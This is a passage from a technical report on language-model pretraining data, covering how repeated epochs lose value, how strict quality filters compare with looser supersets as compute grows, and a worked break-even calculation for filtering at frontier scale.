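If we treat all 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM-Baseline as unique for now, training for ten epochs gives 3.8 × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−9/15.4))], or about 30 trillion effective tokens.

| Epochs | Tokens read (trillions) | Effective tokens (trillions) | Value of the last pass, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 100% |
| 4 | 15.2 | 14 | 82% |
| 10 | 38 | 30 | 56% |
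| 40 | 152 | 58 | 8% |
| Limit | No limit | 62 | 0% |

For the same model, forty epochs take four times as much compute as ten but give less than twice as many effective tokens.

The estimate for four epochs has good direct support. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. The limit of 62 trillion is much less certain because it depends almost entirely on R*. The value of 15.4 comes from a fit that discounts both repeated text and parameters beyond what the unique text can support, which is about 190 billion for 3.8 trillion tokens. A fit to the same 182 runs that discounted only repeated text gave an R* of 2.9.

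*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this instability to the underlying one-epoch scaling law. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken that law's constants from another group's experiments, and the constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in the one-epoch losses of Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to a slightly different selection of the same runs, R* rose to 23.8. They also trained their own models on FineWeb with two strengths of weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each step and makes memorisation harder. The table applies each R* to 3.8 trillion unique tokens.

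| Runs behind the fit | R* | 4 epochs (trillions) | 10 epochs (trillions) | Limit (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, only text discounted | 2.9 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 13 | 24 | 33 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 14 | 29 | 57 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, text and parameters discounted | 15.4 | 14 | 30 | 62 |
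| The Muennighoff runs with refitted constants | 23.8 | 15 | 32 | 94 |

The estimates for four epochs are within about 10 percent of one another, except for the one in the first row, which uses the poorly fitting constants. The limits differ by almost a factor of three. R* evidently depends on the training recipe and the fitting method as well as on the text.

### Ten epochs of filtered text against one of its superset

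A developer who is short of filtered text can repeat it or loosen the filter. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using DCLM-Baseline, the top tenth of a larger dataset as ranked by DCLM's quality classifier. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline gave a higher average on DCLM's 22 tasks than one epoch of the larger dataset, with the same total number of tokens. This held at compute budgets that differed by orders of magnitude, and the lead was larger on MMLU.

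The result depended on raising the weight decay. The table shows the 22-task average for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens in total.

| Epochs of DCLM-Baseline text | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Going from one epoch to ten lowered the score by 6.1 points at the default weight decay, but by only 2.7 with the best setting in each row. Fang and colleagues suggest scaling weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of repeats. At ten epochs that is about three times the default, although doubling it worked better in this test.

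We can roughly compare these losses with the formula by using the DCLM runs described earlier, where doubling the tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model added 4.8 points to the same average. If the larger model gains at a similar rate, ten epochs were worth about four epochs of fresh data at the default weight decay and about seven at the better setting. The formula gives 7.8, which is close for a well-tuned run but much too high for an untuned one.

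Tokens per parameter also made a large difference. With more tokens per parameter, Fang and colleagues could repeat DCLM-Baseline more times before its score fell to that of the unrepeated superset. Enlarging the model without adding tokens lowered that number of repeats, and enlarging both together had no consistent effect. A strict filter therefore hurts an overtrained small model less than a compute-optimal one that repeats its text the same number of times.

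C4, the superset and DCLM-Baseline all lost value at a similar rate when repeated, as measured by loss on C4. DCLM-Baseline performed best because its text was more valuable to begin with. The comparison also favours the strict filter in one respect, since the superset run never repeated any text. Fang and colleagues expect that if text became much scarcer than compute, a couple of epochs of the superset would beat very many epochs of DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues go further, claiming that not filtering at all eventually becomes the best option.

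### Repeating good documents more often

Each extra epoch repeats every document once, but a developer could instead repeat the best documents most often. Fang and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens chosen from DCLM-Baseline in different ways.

They first found that the number of copies of a document is a sign of its quality. A plain random sample scored 44.4 on the 22-task average. When they removed near copies from the whole dataset before sampling, the score fell to 41.7, because pages with many copies no longer had a better chance of selection. A dataset with one copy of each document that had at least seven copies scored 45.8, even though this discarded more than 96 percent of the documents. They then ranked documents by classifier score and by number of copies, and gave each document the worse of its two ranks. A dataset with one copy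 of each top-ranked document scored 46.1 on the average and 46.0 on MMLU, compared with 42.2 on MMLU for the random sample.

The dataset had enough text that none of it needed to be repeated. To simulate a shortage, the team drew a 280-billion-token sample that preserved the dataset's duplicates, then used the classifier score to build training sets of 138 billion tokens from it.

| How often each document appears | 22-task average | MMLU |
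|---|---|---|
| As often as in the original dataset | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| About three times, for every document | 40.4 | 28.3 |
| Five times, for the best documents only | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| Up to five times, with more copies of better documents | 41.2 | 30.4 |

Most of the gain came from removing the accidental pattern of duplicates. Giving better documents more copies added less than a point. Resampling adds no new text, so it counts as selection from a fixed pool. With resampling, a developer does not have to choose a single cutoff between text to repeat and text to discard.

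*InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fits a scaling law for this kind of uneven mix. The law resembles the repetition formula, but returns diminish separately for each quality band, and sooner for larger models. It predicted the losses of new runs with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens to within 1 percent. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 300 billion tokens on text from a 500-billion-token source, it predicts that the best mix takes 55 percent of the training tokens from the top-scoring 5 percent of the source. For a trillion-token run, that share falls to 40 percent, though training would still go through the top band about 16 times and the third band only about twice.

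### When another epoch makes the model worse

In the formula, D′ always rises with R, so it never predicts that an extra epoch will do harm, however little it helps. However, when Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens for more and more epochs, its held-out loss fell and then rose. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the same pattern in some of their runs and left most of those runs out of their fit.

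Kim and colleagues then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together. The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value, and the best number of epochs was 8 or 16, depending on model size. With these settings, loss kept falling as they enlarged the model to 1.4 billion parameters. The standard recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much unique text to match that model. Averaging the predictions of five such models raised the figure to 3.75. They estimate that the limit is 2.29 for a single model of unlimited size and 5.17 for an unlimited number of such models averaged together.

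These gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition, because the standard recipe also used its best number of epochs. The formula's limit may therefore be too low for a developer with plenty of compute. But training five models takes five times the compute of training one, so this method does little to raise a compute multiplier. The experiments also stopped at 1.6 billion unique tokens, less than a two-thousandth of DCLM-Baseline. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a form of regularisation that takes less compute, in which the model also practises predicting text from partly masked passages, helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

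Lovelace and colleagues propose a different formula that allows loss to rise:

L = E + A/N^α + B/[U(1 + R)]^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the loss that no amount of training removes, the loss from having too few parameters, and the loss from training on too few tokens. These terms count repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term adds a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. This formula explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated data, compared with 58 percent for the effective-token formula. Strong weight decay reduced the constant P by about 70 percent.

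The choice of formula affects how large a model a developer should train and for how many epochs. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the best choice under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs. Under a more flexible version of the penalty formula, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model did better, with 1.34 bits per byte across 19 tasks compared with 1.40.

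Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens most directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, comparing repeated runs with measured one-epoch runs of the same model size. A second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of fresh text. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh text after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. With an R* of 15.4, the formula predicts about 25 epochs. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could check ended with a higher loss than one epoch over the same text. Their models in this experiment had at most 361 million parameters and used no weight decay, so the results are probably pessimistic for a well-tuned run.

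Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition depends mainly on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. In the ten-epoch test by Fang and colleagues, this ratio was 9/2, or 4.5. For a trillion-parameter model trained for ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline, it would be 9/3.8, or about 2.4. If the rule holds at that scale, repetition would harm the trillion-parameter model less than it harmed the model in the test.

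### When repetition is uneven

Datasets also contain unplanned repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on a mix in which 90 percent of the tokens were fresh and 10 percent came from a small pool of repeated documents. They kept total compute fixed and varied the size of the pool, which changed how often each document appeared.

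Repeating a moderately small pool of text did the most damage. For the largest model, the worst case was a 4.5-million-token pool seen about 155 times. In that case, the model did no better than one trained on fresh text with 67 percent of the compute. A smaller pool repeated more often did less harm, perhaps because the model could memorise it without using much of its capacity.

The effective-token formula can't account for a loss this large. Even if the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, 90 percent of its tokens were fresh, so the compute loss should have been about a tenth at most. The repeated text must have made the model worse at predicting other text. The exact 67 percent figure is uncertain because it relies on a scaling law fitted to six runs.

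The most damaging number of appearances fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. If the trend continued to 7 billion parameters, that number would be about 8, which a developer might well choose for high-quality text. But it would fall below one at about 60 billion parameters, which is impossible, so the trend must break down somewhere.

Uneven repetition matters for the 3.8-trillion-token calculation because DCLM-Baseline contains many duplicates. Fang and colleagues found that near copies made up 33 percent of a small version of the dataset and 83 percent of a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl. If the full dataset has only 1.1 trillion unique tokens, as NVIDIA's comparison implies, the average passage already appears about 3.5 times in one epoch. Ten epochs would amount to about 35 passes over the unique tokens and, with an R* of 15.4, would be worth 16 trillion effective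 tokens instead of 30 trillion. The limit would fall from 62 trillion to 18 trillion.

Better documents tend to have more copies, but the lower figures assume that every passage has the same number. Fang and colleagues compared samples of DCLM-Baseline with samples from a version without near copies. The original scored higher after one epoch (55.0 to 53.3) but slightly lower after ten (49.0 to 49.5), and it stayed ahead on MMLU throughout. The samples were small enough to contain few copies, so this test reflects the quality of the duplicated pages more than the harm from repeating them.

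## Checking whether the gain survives at larger scale

Most of the multipliers above come from runs of 10¹⁷ to 10²² operations, while the largest training runs now use more than 10²⁶. A filter's advantage could shrink at that scale even if the filter ranks documents equally well, because bigger runs repeat filtered text more often and bigger models may be harmed less by bad text.

### A threshold that loosens with compute

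*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that the gain from filtering can reverse with longer training. It tested models that match images to captions, comparing training on 128 million image-caption pairs from the web with training on only the 10 percent whose images and captions matched best, as judged by an existing model. After 128 million training samples, average accuracy across 18 tasks was 7.5 points higher with the filtered pairs. Beyond about 450 million samples, by which point the model had seen each filtered pair some 35 times, the unfiltered pairs gave better results.

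To model this, they divided the top 40 percent of the pairs into four equal bands by quality score and fitted a curve to each:

error = a × nᵇ + d

Here n is the number of samples seen, d is the error that no amount of training removes, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the band is. The best band had a b of −0.18 and the worst −0.10. Doubling the number of samples therefore cut the reducible error by about 12 percent with the best band and 7 percent with the worst.

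Repetition weakens b. After k passes over a band, the next pass has the value b × (½)^(k/τ), where τ is the band's half-life in passes. By the fourth repeat, another pass over the best band was less useful than a first pass over a worse one. For a mixture of p equal bands, Goyal and colleagues averaged the b values and multiplied each half-life by p:

b of the mixture = (1/p) × Σ bᵢ × (½)^(k/(pτᵢ))

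A wider selection starts out less useful but stays useful for longer. This formula makes it possible to predict the results of a mixture without training on it. For ImageNet, a standard image classification test, the best choice was the top 10 percent for runs of up to 100 million samples (about 8 passes over that data), the top 20 percent for up to 350 million (about 14 passes), and the top 30 percent beyond that.

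The numbers from these image-caption models don't carry over to language models. Half-lives grow with the size of the mixture because image-caption models learn by comparing each image with the captions of other pairs, so a larger pool provides many more new comparisons. Language models don't learn this way. Goyal and colleagues also say it is unclear whether their constants would hold for a pool 100 times as large.

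For text, the evidence is mixed on whether the best filter becomes looser as runs get larger. The BETR team reported that it does. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in runs of up to about 10²¹ operations once they accounted for noise, and they suspect that BETR's use of extrapolation explains the difference. Because they always kept enough text to avoid repetition, their experiments could show whether bigger models tolerate worse text, but not whether a shortage of text forces developers to loosen the filter.

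### Training on unfiltered text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested both effects together by looking for the best loss achievable with each dataset at any compute budget. Training on the whole web until the gains stop would take more compute than anyone has, so they drew random samples of DCLM's raw pool, the smallest with 670 million tokens. They applied the usual filters to each sample and trained models for more and more epochs until the gains levelled off or their compute ran out.

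| Filter | Tokens left (millions) |
|---|---|
| None | 670 |
| At least two everyday English words | 338 |
| Little internal repetition | 304 |
| English only | 189 |
| All the RefinedWeb-style rules | 87 |
| Full DCLM pipeline | 14 |

They judged the models by their average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of model-written educational text. All three are much cleaner than the raw pool, so any bias in this measure should favour filtering.

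The outcome depended on model size. With 15 million parameters, the raw sample showed no sign of overtaking the datasets from the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs. With 330 million parameters, it overtook all five filtered datasets, and with 1 billion it did so after fewer tokens. As compute increased, the raw sample went from the worst of the six datasets to the best.

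The full DCLM pipeline may have done badly because it left only 14 million tokens, which is very little for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-filtered text, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. With a large enough model and enough training, the raw sample still gave better results than the filtered text. Scores on three fairly easy benchmarks followed roughly the same pattern, though with much more noise.

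The crossovers may still have come too early. Mohri and colleagues tried weight decay values only from 0.1 to 0.5, which may be too weak for heavy repetition, judging by the results of Kim and colleagues. Stronger weight decay would probably have helped the filtered sets more than the raw sample, because filtered sets need more repetition.

### Why junk does little harm to a large model

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. One was random strings built from a list of 10,000 made-up words. The other was real web pages from outside the sample with their words shuffled. In the most extreme test, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was ordinary text.

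Shuffled pages and random strings both made the 15-million-parameter model worse. At 330 million parameters, the models trained on datasets with shuffled pages, except the most extreme one, overtook the model trained on the plain sample after about 11 billion training tokens. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough model can learn from that. Random strings contain no such information, but they did less damage as the models grew.

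Shuffled text did have one lasting drawback. The models trained with shuffled pages lost their advantage on the first token of a document, where no earlier text shows whether the words will be in order.

A simple mathematical model offers an explanation. Suppose a model predicts its output by multiplying the input by a matrix of rank r, which limits it to r independent patterns. The data comes from k tasks with one pattern each, and the inputs of different tasks are easy to tell apart. Apart from random noise, the lowest possible error is

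σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₖ

where the σ² terms are the sizes of the patterns, from largest to smallest. A pattern is larger if it is more common in the data.

For example, suppose spam contains one pattern of size 5 and useful text contains two patterns of sizes 4 and 3. A model with room for two patterns minimizes its total error by learning the spam pattern and the larger useful one, which leaves an error of 3. If a filter removes the spam, the model can learn both useful patterns. A model with room for three patterns learns them all without the filter, so filtering doesn't help it.

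This explains why a large model can train on spam without harm, but not why extra low-quality text would improve it. It also assumes unlimited data and leaves out the compute spent training on the spam, which is the main thing a filter saves.

False statements are a different problem, because they look like true ones and extra capacity doesn't help a model separate them. Mohri and colleagues derive a formula for this case. Let P be the share of relevant pages that give the right answer, and suppose a filter keeps a share t of the right pages and f of the wrong ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on that answer by

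−ln[P + (1 − P) × f/t]

This is positive only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong pages than of the right ones. A search of the raw pool for keywords from MMLU questions, with a language model judging the matches, gives an estimate of how common wrong pages are. In medical genetics, the worst of the four subjects listed, an average of 2.80 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. If we count every page equally, P is about 0.92, and a filter that removed every wrong page would lower the loss by only about 0.08. The check was brief and covered subjects with distinctive keywords.

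### Extrapolating to the whole pool

The next experiments compared the raw pool with text filtered by the RefinedWeb-style rules alone, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how long a 1-billion-parameter model had to train before raw text gave a lower loss than filtered text.

| Raw sample | Epochs needed | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
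| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 6 × 10²⁰ |

The largest sample is 15 times the size of the smallest but needed 150 times as much compute. An 80-million-parameter model reached a crossover on the smallest sample but not on the largest, so a larger sample requires a larger model as well as a longer run.

Mohri and colleagues used two rules to extend this pattern to all 240 trillion tokens. One fixes the number of tokens at 600 per parameter, following the DeepSeek V4 model, and the other fixes the number of epochs at four. For each model size, either rule gives a pool size and a compute budget at which raw text performs as well as filtered text. Each rule's points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extending either line to the whole pool gives a crossover near 10³⁰ operations.

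Under C ≈ 6ND, these rules describe very different runs:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | about 42 |
| Four epochs | 170 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

Either run would be far larger than current ones. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for frontier pretraining, and the crossover would need 2,000 times that. They also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ operations by 2030, a tenth of what the crossover would need.

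Anthropic's models are further from the point where filtering stops helping. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes training after pretraining. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models may have used more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and not just more compute, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If that continues, developers could build much stronger models without getting close to the point where filtering stops helping.

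### How far to trust 10³⁰

The extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The whole pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest sample, and 10³⁰ operations is more than a billion times the compute of the last crossover in the table above. Each line is fitted to only five points, one for each model size the team trained, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Some of the crossovers are also projections, from runs that stopped too soon to reach them.

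The whole pool has 120,000 times as much text as the 2-billion-token sample, and the predicted compute is about 3 × 10¹⁰ times as large, so the compute needed grows roughly with the square of the pool's size. An exponent of 1.9 would put the crossover at about 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations, and an exponent of 2.2 would put it at about 5 × 10³⁰. A small error in the exponent therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than 30, but even the lower estimate is hundreds of times current frontier compute.

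The same relationship implies that, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, raw text would work better than filtered text only if the developer had no more than about 5 or 6 trillion raw tokens. That is about 2 percent of DCLM's pool, so a developer with access to Common Crawl has far more text than this. The limit could matter for a language with little text on the web.

Other differences between the experiments and real training could move the crossover either way:

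- **Architecture:** The models were all dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in every prediction. Mohri and colleagues warn that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, may be less stable and need more careful data selection.
- **Order and weighting:** They showed every document equally often and in no special order. A developer could keep the whole pool and repeat the better documents more often, or save them for the end of training. This would probably beat both the raw pool and a strict filter.
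- **Duplicates:** The whole pool contains far more copies than the small samples did, so it holds less distinct text than its size suggests, which could bring the crossover closer. Heavy repetition of spam could also do damage that the small samples didn't reveal.
- **Newer text:** The pool ends in 2022. Later crawls contain more machine-written pages, with unknown effects.
- **Yardstick:** Quality classifiers tend to raise benchmark scores more reliably than they lower loss. If benchmarks are the goal, filtering may stay worthwhile for longer.

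The result also concerns only loose rules, which would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the whole pool. A compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 41 trillion tokens, or slightly more than one pass through the filtered text. Even at 600 tokens per parameter, the same budget would take only about seven epochs. A shortage of text has therefore barely begun to reduce the gain from simple rules. The same compute-optimal run would need about eleven epochs of DCLM-Baseline, so strict filters will lose their advantage much sooner as compute grows.

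### Why a repeated strict set can still win

Fang and colleagues fixed the total number of training tokens when they found that ten epochs on a strictly filtered dataset beat one epoch on a superset ten times as large. Mohri and colleagues instead compared the best result each dataset could give with any amount of compute, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with that finding.

The repetition formula shows how both can be true. If the strict set contains U tokens, each worth q times as much as the average token in the superset, then with an R* of 15.4, ten epochs of it are worth 7.8 × q × U effective tokens. One epoch of the superset, which is ten times as large, is worth 10 × U, so the strict set is worth more if q is above about 1.3.

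With unlimited compute, each dataset is worth 16.4 times its size. The strict set then gives 16.4 × q × U and the superset 164 × U, so the strict set wins only if q is above 10. Because the strict set makes up a tenth of the superset, q would be exactly 10 if the rejected text were worthless, and lower if it had any value. Under these assumptions, the strict set can win only if the rejected text does harm.

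The gain from filtering can last a long time. If q is 3, the superset catches up with the strict set after about 53 epochs of the strict set, or five epochs of the superset. This calculation leaves out model size, which matters because small models do suffer from bad text. It also treats all rejected pages as equally valuable, whereas a developer would add the best ones first. The best retention rate should therefore rise gradually with compute, long before it makes sense to stop filtering.

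### When better data changes the slope

If better data changed only the coefficients of a scaling law, a multiplier from small runs would hold at any size until text became scarce. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested this with QualityPajama, a suite of 23 datasets built from the same English web text. Fourteen of them come from filters and nine involve rewriting by a language model. The team trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted this law to each dataset:

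L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

They found that filters changed the exponents α and β as well as the coefficients A and B. When a developer divides compute C optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls as C⁻ᵃ, with a = αβ/(α + β). The table compares the values of a that this formula gives for one set of published exponents with those from the team's own compute curves.

| Dataset | α | β | a, calculated | a, from compute curves |
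|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.351 | 0.254 | 0.147 | 0.12 |
| Offensive pages removed | 0.434 | 0.198 | 0.136 | 0.13 |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 0.410 | 0.195 | 0.132 | 0.12 |
| Exact copies also removed | 0.350 | 0.209 | 0.131 | 0.11 |
| Cleaned text, well-linked pages only | 0.350 | 0.183 | 0.120 | 0.10 |

In the calculated column, every filtered dataset has a lower exponent than the starting text, so its loss falls more slowly as compute grows. This lowers the ceiling at large budgets. If filtering lowers a from 0.147 to 0.132 and leaves E unchanged, the multiplier is proportional to C^(0.132/0.147 − 1), or about C^(−0.10), so it halves with each thousandfold increase in compute. A multiplier of 4 at 10²⁰ operations would fall to about 1 at 10²⁶.

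The compute curves show a much smaller change. Their slope is 0.12 both for the starting text and for the text without offensive or badly formatted pages, so by this measure the multiplier would hardly change at larger scale. The direction of the change is therefore more credible than its size. Ardalani and colleagues trained for only a single epoch, so any decline in the multiplier from a flatter slope would add to the losses from repetition.

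Filtered text may also become scarce sooner. In the scaling-law fits, the optimal number of training tokens grows with compute C as C^0.52 for the starting text and as C^0.66 to C^0.70 for the filtered datasets. With a thousand times more compute, a developer would need about 37 times as many tokens of the starting text, or roughly 100 to 130 times as many of the filtered text.

Datasets with higher exponents, which make loss fall faster with scale, also tended to have higher coefficients, which raise it. Many of the loss curves therefore cross, and the best dataset in a small run is often not the best in a large one. Some of this correlation probably comes from the fitting, because over a limited range of model sizes, a steeper curve needs a larger coefficient to pass through the same points.

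The constant E is especially hard to estimate. The estimate was close to zero for 59 percent of the pairs of training dataset and test set, which is implausible because some text is always unpredictable. The team developed a more stable method that reduced this share to 3.3 percent, and the datasets still had different exponents.

The uncertainty in E matters most for deduplication, where Ardalani and colleagues report their largest gains. Removing exact copies kept 83 percent of the text and, by their estimate, cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. Also removing near copies cut it by another factor of 10, but they put the total at 300 instead of 1,000, so they can't have measured all three factors at the same loss. The fitted E was 0.50 before deduplication and 0.05 after it. At the compute budget of Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, most of the predicted difference in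 loss comes from that change in E. If the true values of E are closer together, deduplication cuts compute by far less than a factor of 100.

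## Calculating the net gain for a given training budget

A simple calculation combines the gain from a strict filter with the efficiency lost by repeating the text it keeps. It uses round numbers for illustration and is not a published result.

Suppose a developer can train on either of two datasets. The strict set has 3.8 trillion tokens, like DCLM-Baseline. The loose set includes the strict set and has 38 trillion tokens in total, slightly more than simple rules would leave of DCLM's raw pool. Assume that a fresh strict token is worth three average loose ones, and that both sets lose value with repetition at the rate Muennighoff and colleagues estimated (R* = 15.4).

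The factor of 3 is close to the 2.6-fold compute saving from DCLM's classifier on rule-cleaned text. Some evidence also supports using one R* for both sets. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, they got an R* of 7.5, compared with 7.8 for the less strictly filtered FineWeb.

Let g(x) be the number of passes over fresh data that x epochs are worth under the repetition formula, with g(x) = x for x ≤ 1.

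For a run of D trillion tokens, the advantage of the strict set is

[3 × 3.8 × g(D/3.8)] / [38 × g(D/38)]

The table gives the value of each set in trillions of fresh loose tokens.

| Training tokens (trillions) | Epochs, strict | Epochs, loose | Value, strict | Value, loose | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 11 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 38 | 10 | 1 | 89 | 38 | 2.3 |
| 152 | 40 | 4 | 173 | 142 | 1.2 |
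| 202 | 53 | 5.3 | 181 | 181 | 1.0 |

In any longer run, the loose set gives better results.

### From tokens to compute

A training run of D tokens at t tokens per parameter takes 6D²/t operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the break-even point is about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, for a model with 10 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio Mohri and colleagues used, it is about 4 × 10²⁶, for a model with 340 billion.

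| Training compute | Tokens at 20 per parameter (trillions) | Advantage | Tokens at 600 per parameter (trillions) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 3.0 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 10²⁵ | 5.8 | 3.0 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 18 | 2.7 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 | 2.3 | 224 | 0.9 |
| 10²⁸ | 183 | 1.1 | 1,000 | 0.4 |

At 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the frontier of pretraining, the strict set more than doubles the value of each token in a compute-optimal run but is slightly worse than the loose set in a heavily overtrained one. If the figure is below 1, the developer should use the loose set, and strict filtering saves nothing compared with it. Both break-even points are well below the 10³⁰ operations at which even simple rules might stop helping.

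These advantages are ratios of token value, which can differ from compute multipliers. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half the reducible loss depends on model size and half on tokens, each with an exponent of 0.3. A developer with fresh loose text could match a threefold token advantage by using 2.7 times the compute to train a larger model on a larger dataset.

The developer with strict text can also choose a different model size. If the text is fresh, the lowest achievable loss depends only on the product of parameters and effective tokens. Strict text triples that product for the same compute, so the compute multiplier is exactly 3 when both developers choose the best model size. The strict run would use a larger model and about 7 tokens per parameter instead of 20, which would also delay repetition.

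### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Advantage at 38 trillion tokens | Advantage at 152 trillion | Break-even (trillions of tokens) | Break-even compute, 20 per parameter | Break-even compute, 600 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 1.2 | 202 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Strict token worth 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 110 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
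| Strict token worth 5 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 406 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Strict set three times larger | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1,350 | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1.8 × 10²⁸ |
| Repetition costs more (R* = 7.8) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 104 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Repetition costs less (R* = 23.8) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 311 | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁷ |

The gain at 38 trillion tokens depends most on the value of a fresh strict token, because the advantage is proportional to that value. The break-even point depends most on the size of the strict set. Tripling the set changes the break-even point by a factor of more than 6 in tokens and more than 40 in compute. The number of tokens per parameter matters nearly as much for compute, since raising it from 20 to 600 lowers the break-even budget by a factor of 30.

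The size of the strict set has such a large effect because the break-even point depends mainly on the share of the loose set's total value that the strict set contains. In the original case that share is 3 × 3.8/38, or 30 percent. It is 20 percent if a strict token is worth 2, 50 percent if it is worth 5, and 90 percent if the strict set is three times larger. At 100 percent, the rejected text would be worthless and the loose set would never catch up.

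A strict set therefore can't be both very large and much better than average. A 17.1-trillion-token subset, the size of Atlantic-CC, would make up 45 percent of the loose set. Each of its tokens could be worth at most 2.2 average tokens, unless the rejected text were harmful. Tripling the strict set while keeping the factor of 3 is optimistic, because the rejected text would then have to be almost worthless. Doubling it is more plausible and puts the break-even at about 530 trillion tokens.

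Duplicates, by contrast, lower the break-even to about 58 trillion tokens and a twelfth of the compute if every passage in both sets appears about 3.5 times, as NVIDIA's comparison suggests for DCLM-Baseline.

How much repetition hurts depends partly on the developer's skill at tuning training settings. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) points out that existing recommendations for limited data are suboptimal because they keep these settings the same at every scale. Better tuning could reduce the harm from repetition and so raise the break-even budget.

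### Repeating good text more often

Under the same assumptions, a developer would gain by combining the two kinds of text and repeating the better one more often. If strict tokens are worth 3 and the average loose token is worth 1, the rejected tokens are worth about 0.78 each. After n repeats, another pass over the strict set is worth 3 × e^(−n/15.4) per token. This value falls below 0.78 after about 21 repeats, or 83 trillion training tokens. At that point, the developer should start adding rejected text.

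At 202 trillion tokens, where the strict and loose sets are equally good, the best mix uses the strict set about 24 times and the rejected text about three times. This mix is worth 1.27 times as much as the loose set with every document repeated equally. At 5 × 10²⁶ operations and 600 tokens per parameter, the best mix has an advantage of 1.2, compared with 0.9 for the strict set alone. The gain from selection therefore shrinks more slowly than the two-set comparison suggests. Dividing the text into more than two quality bands would increase the gain if the filter's scores were reliable.

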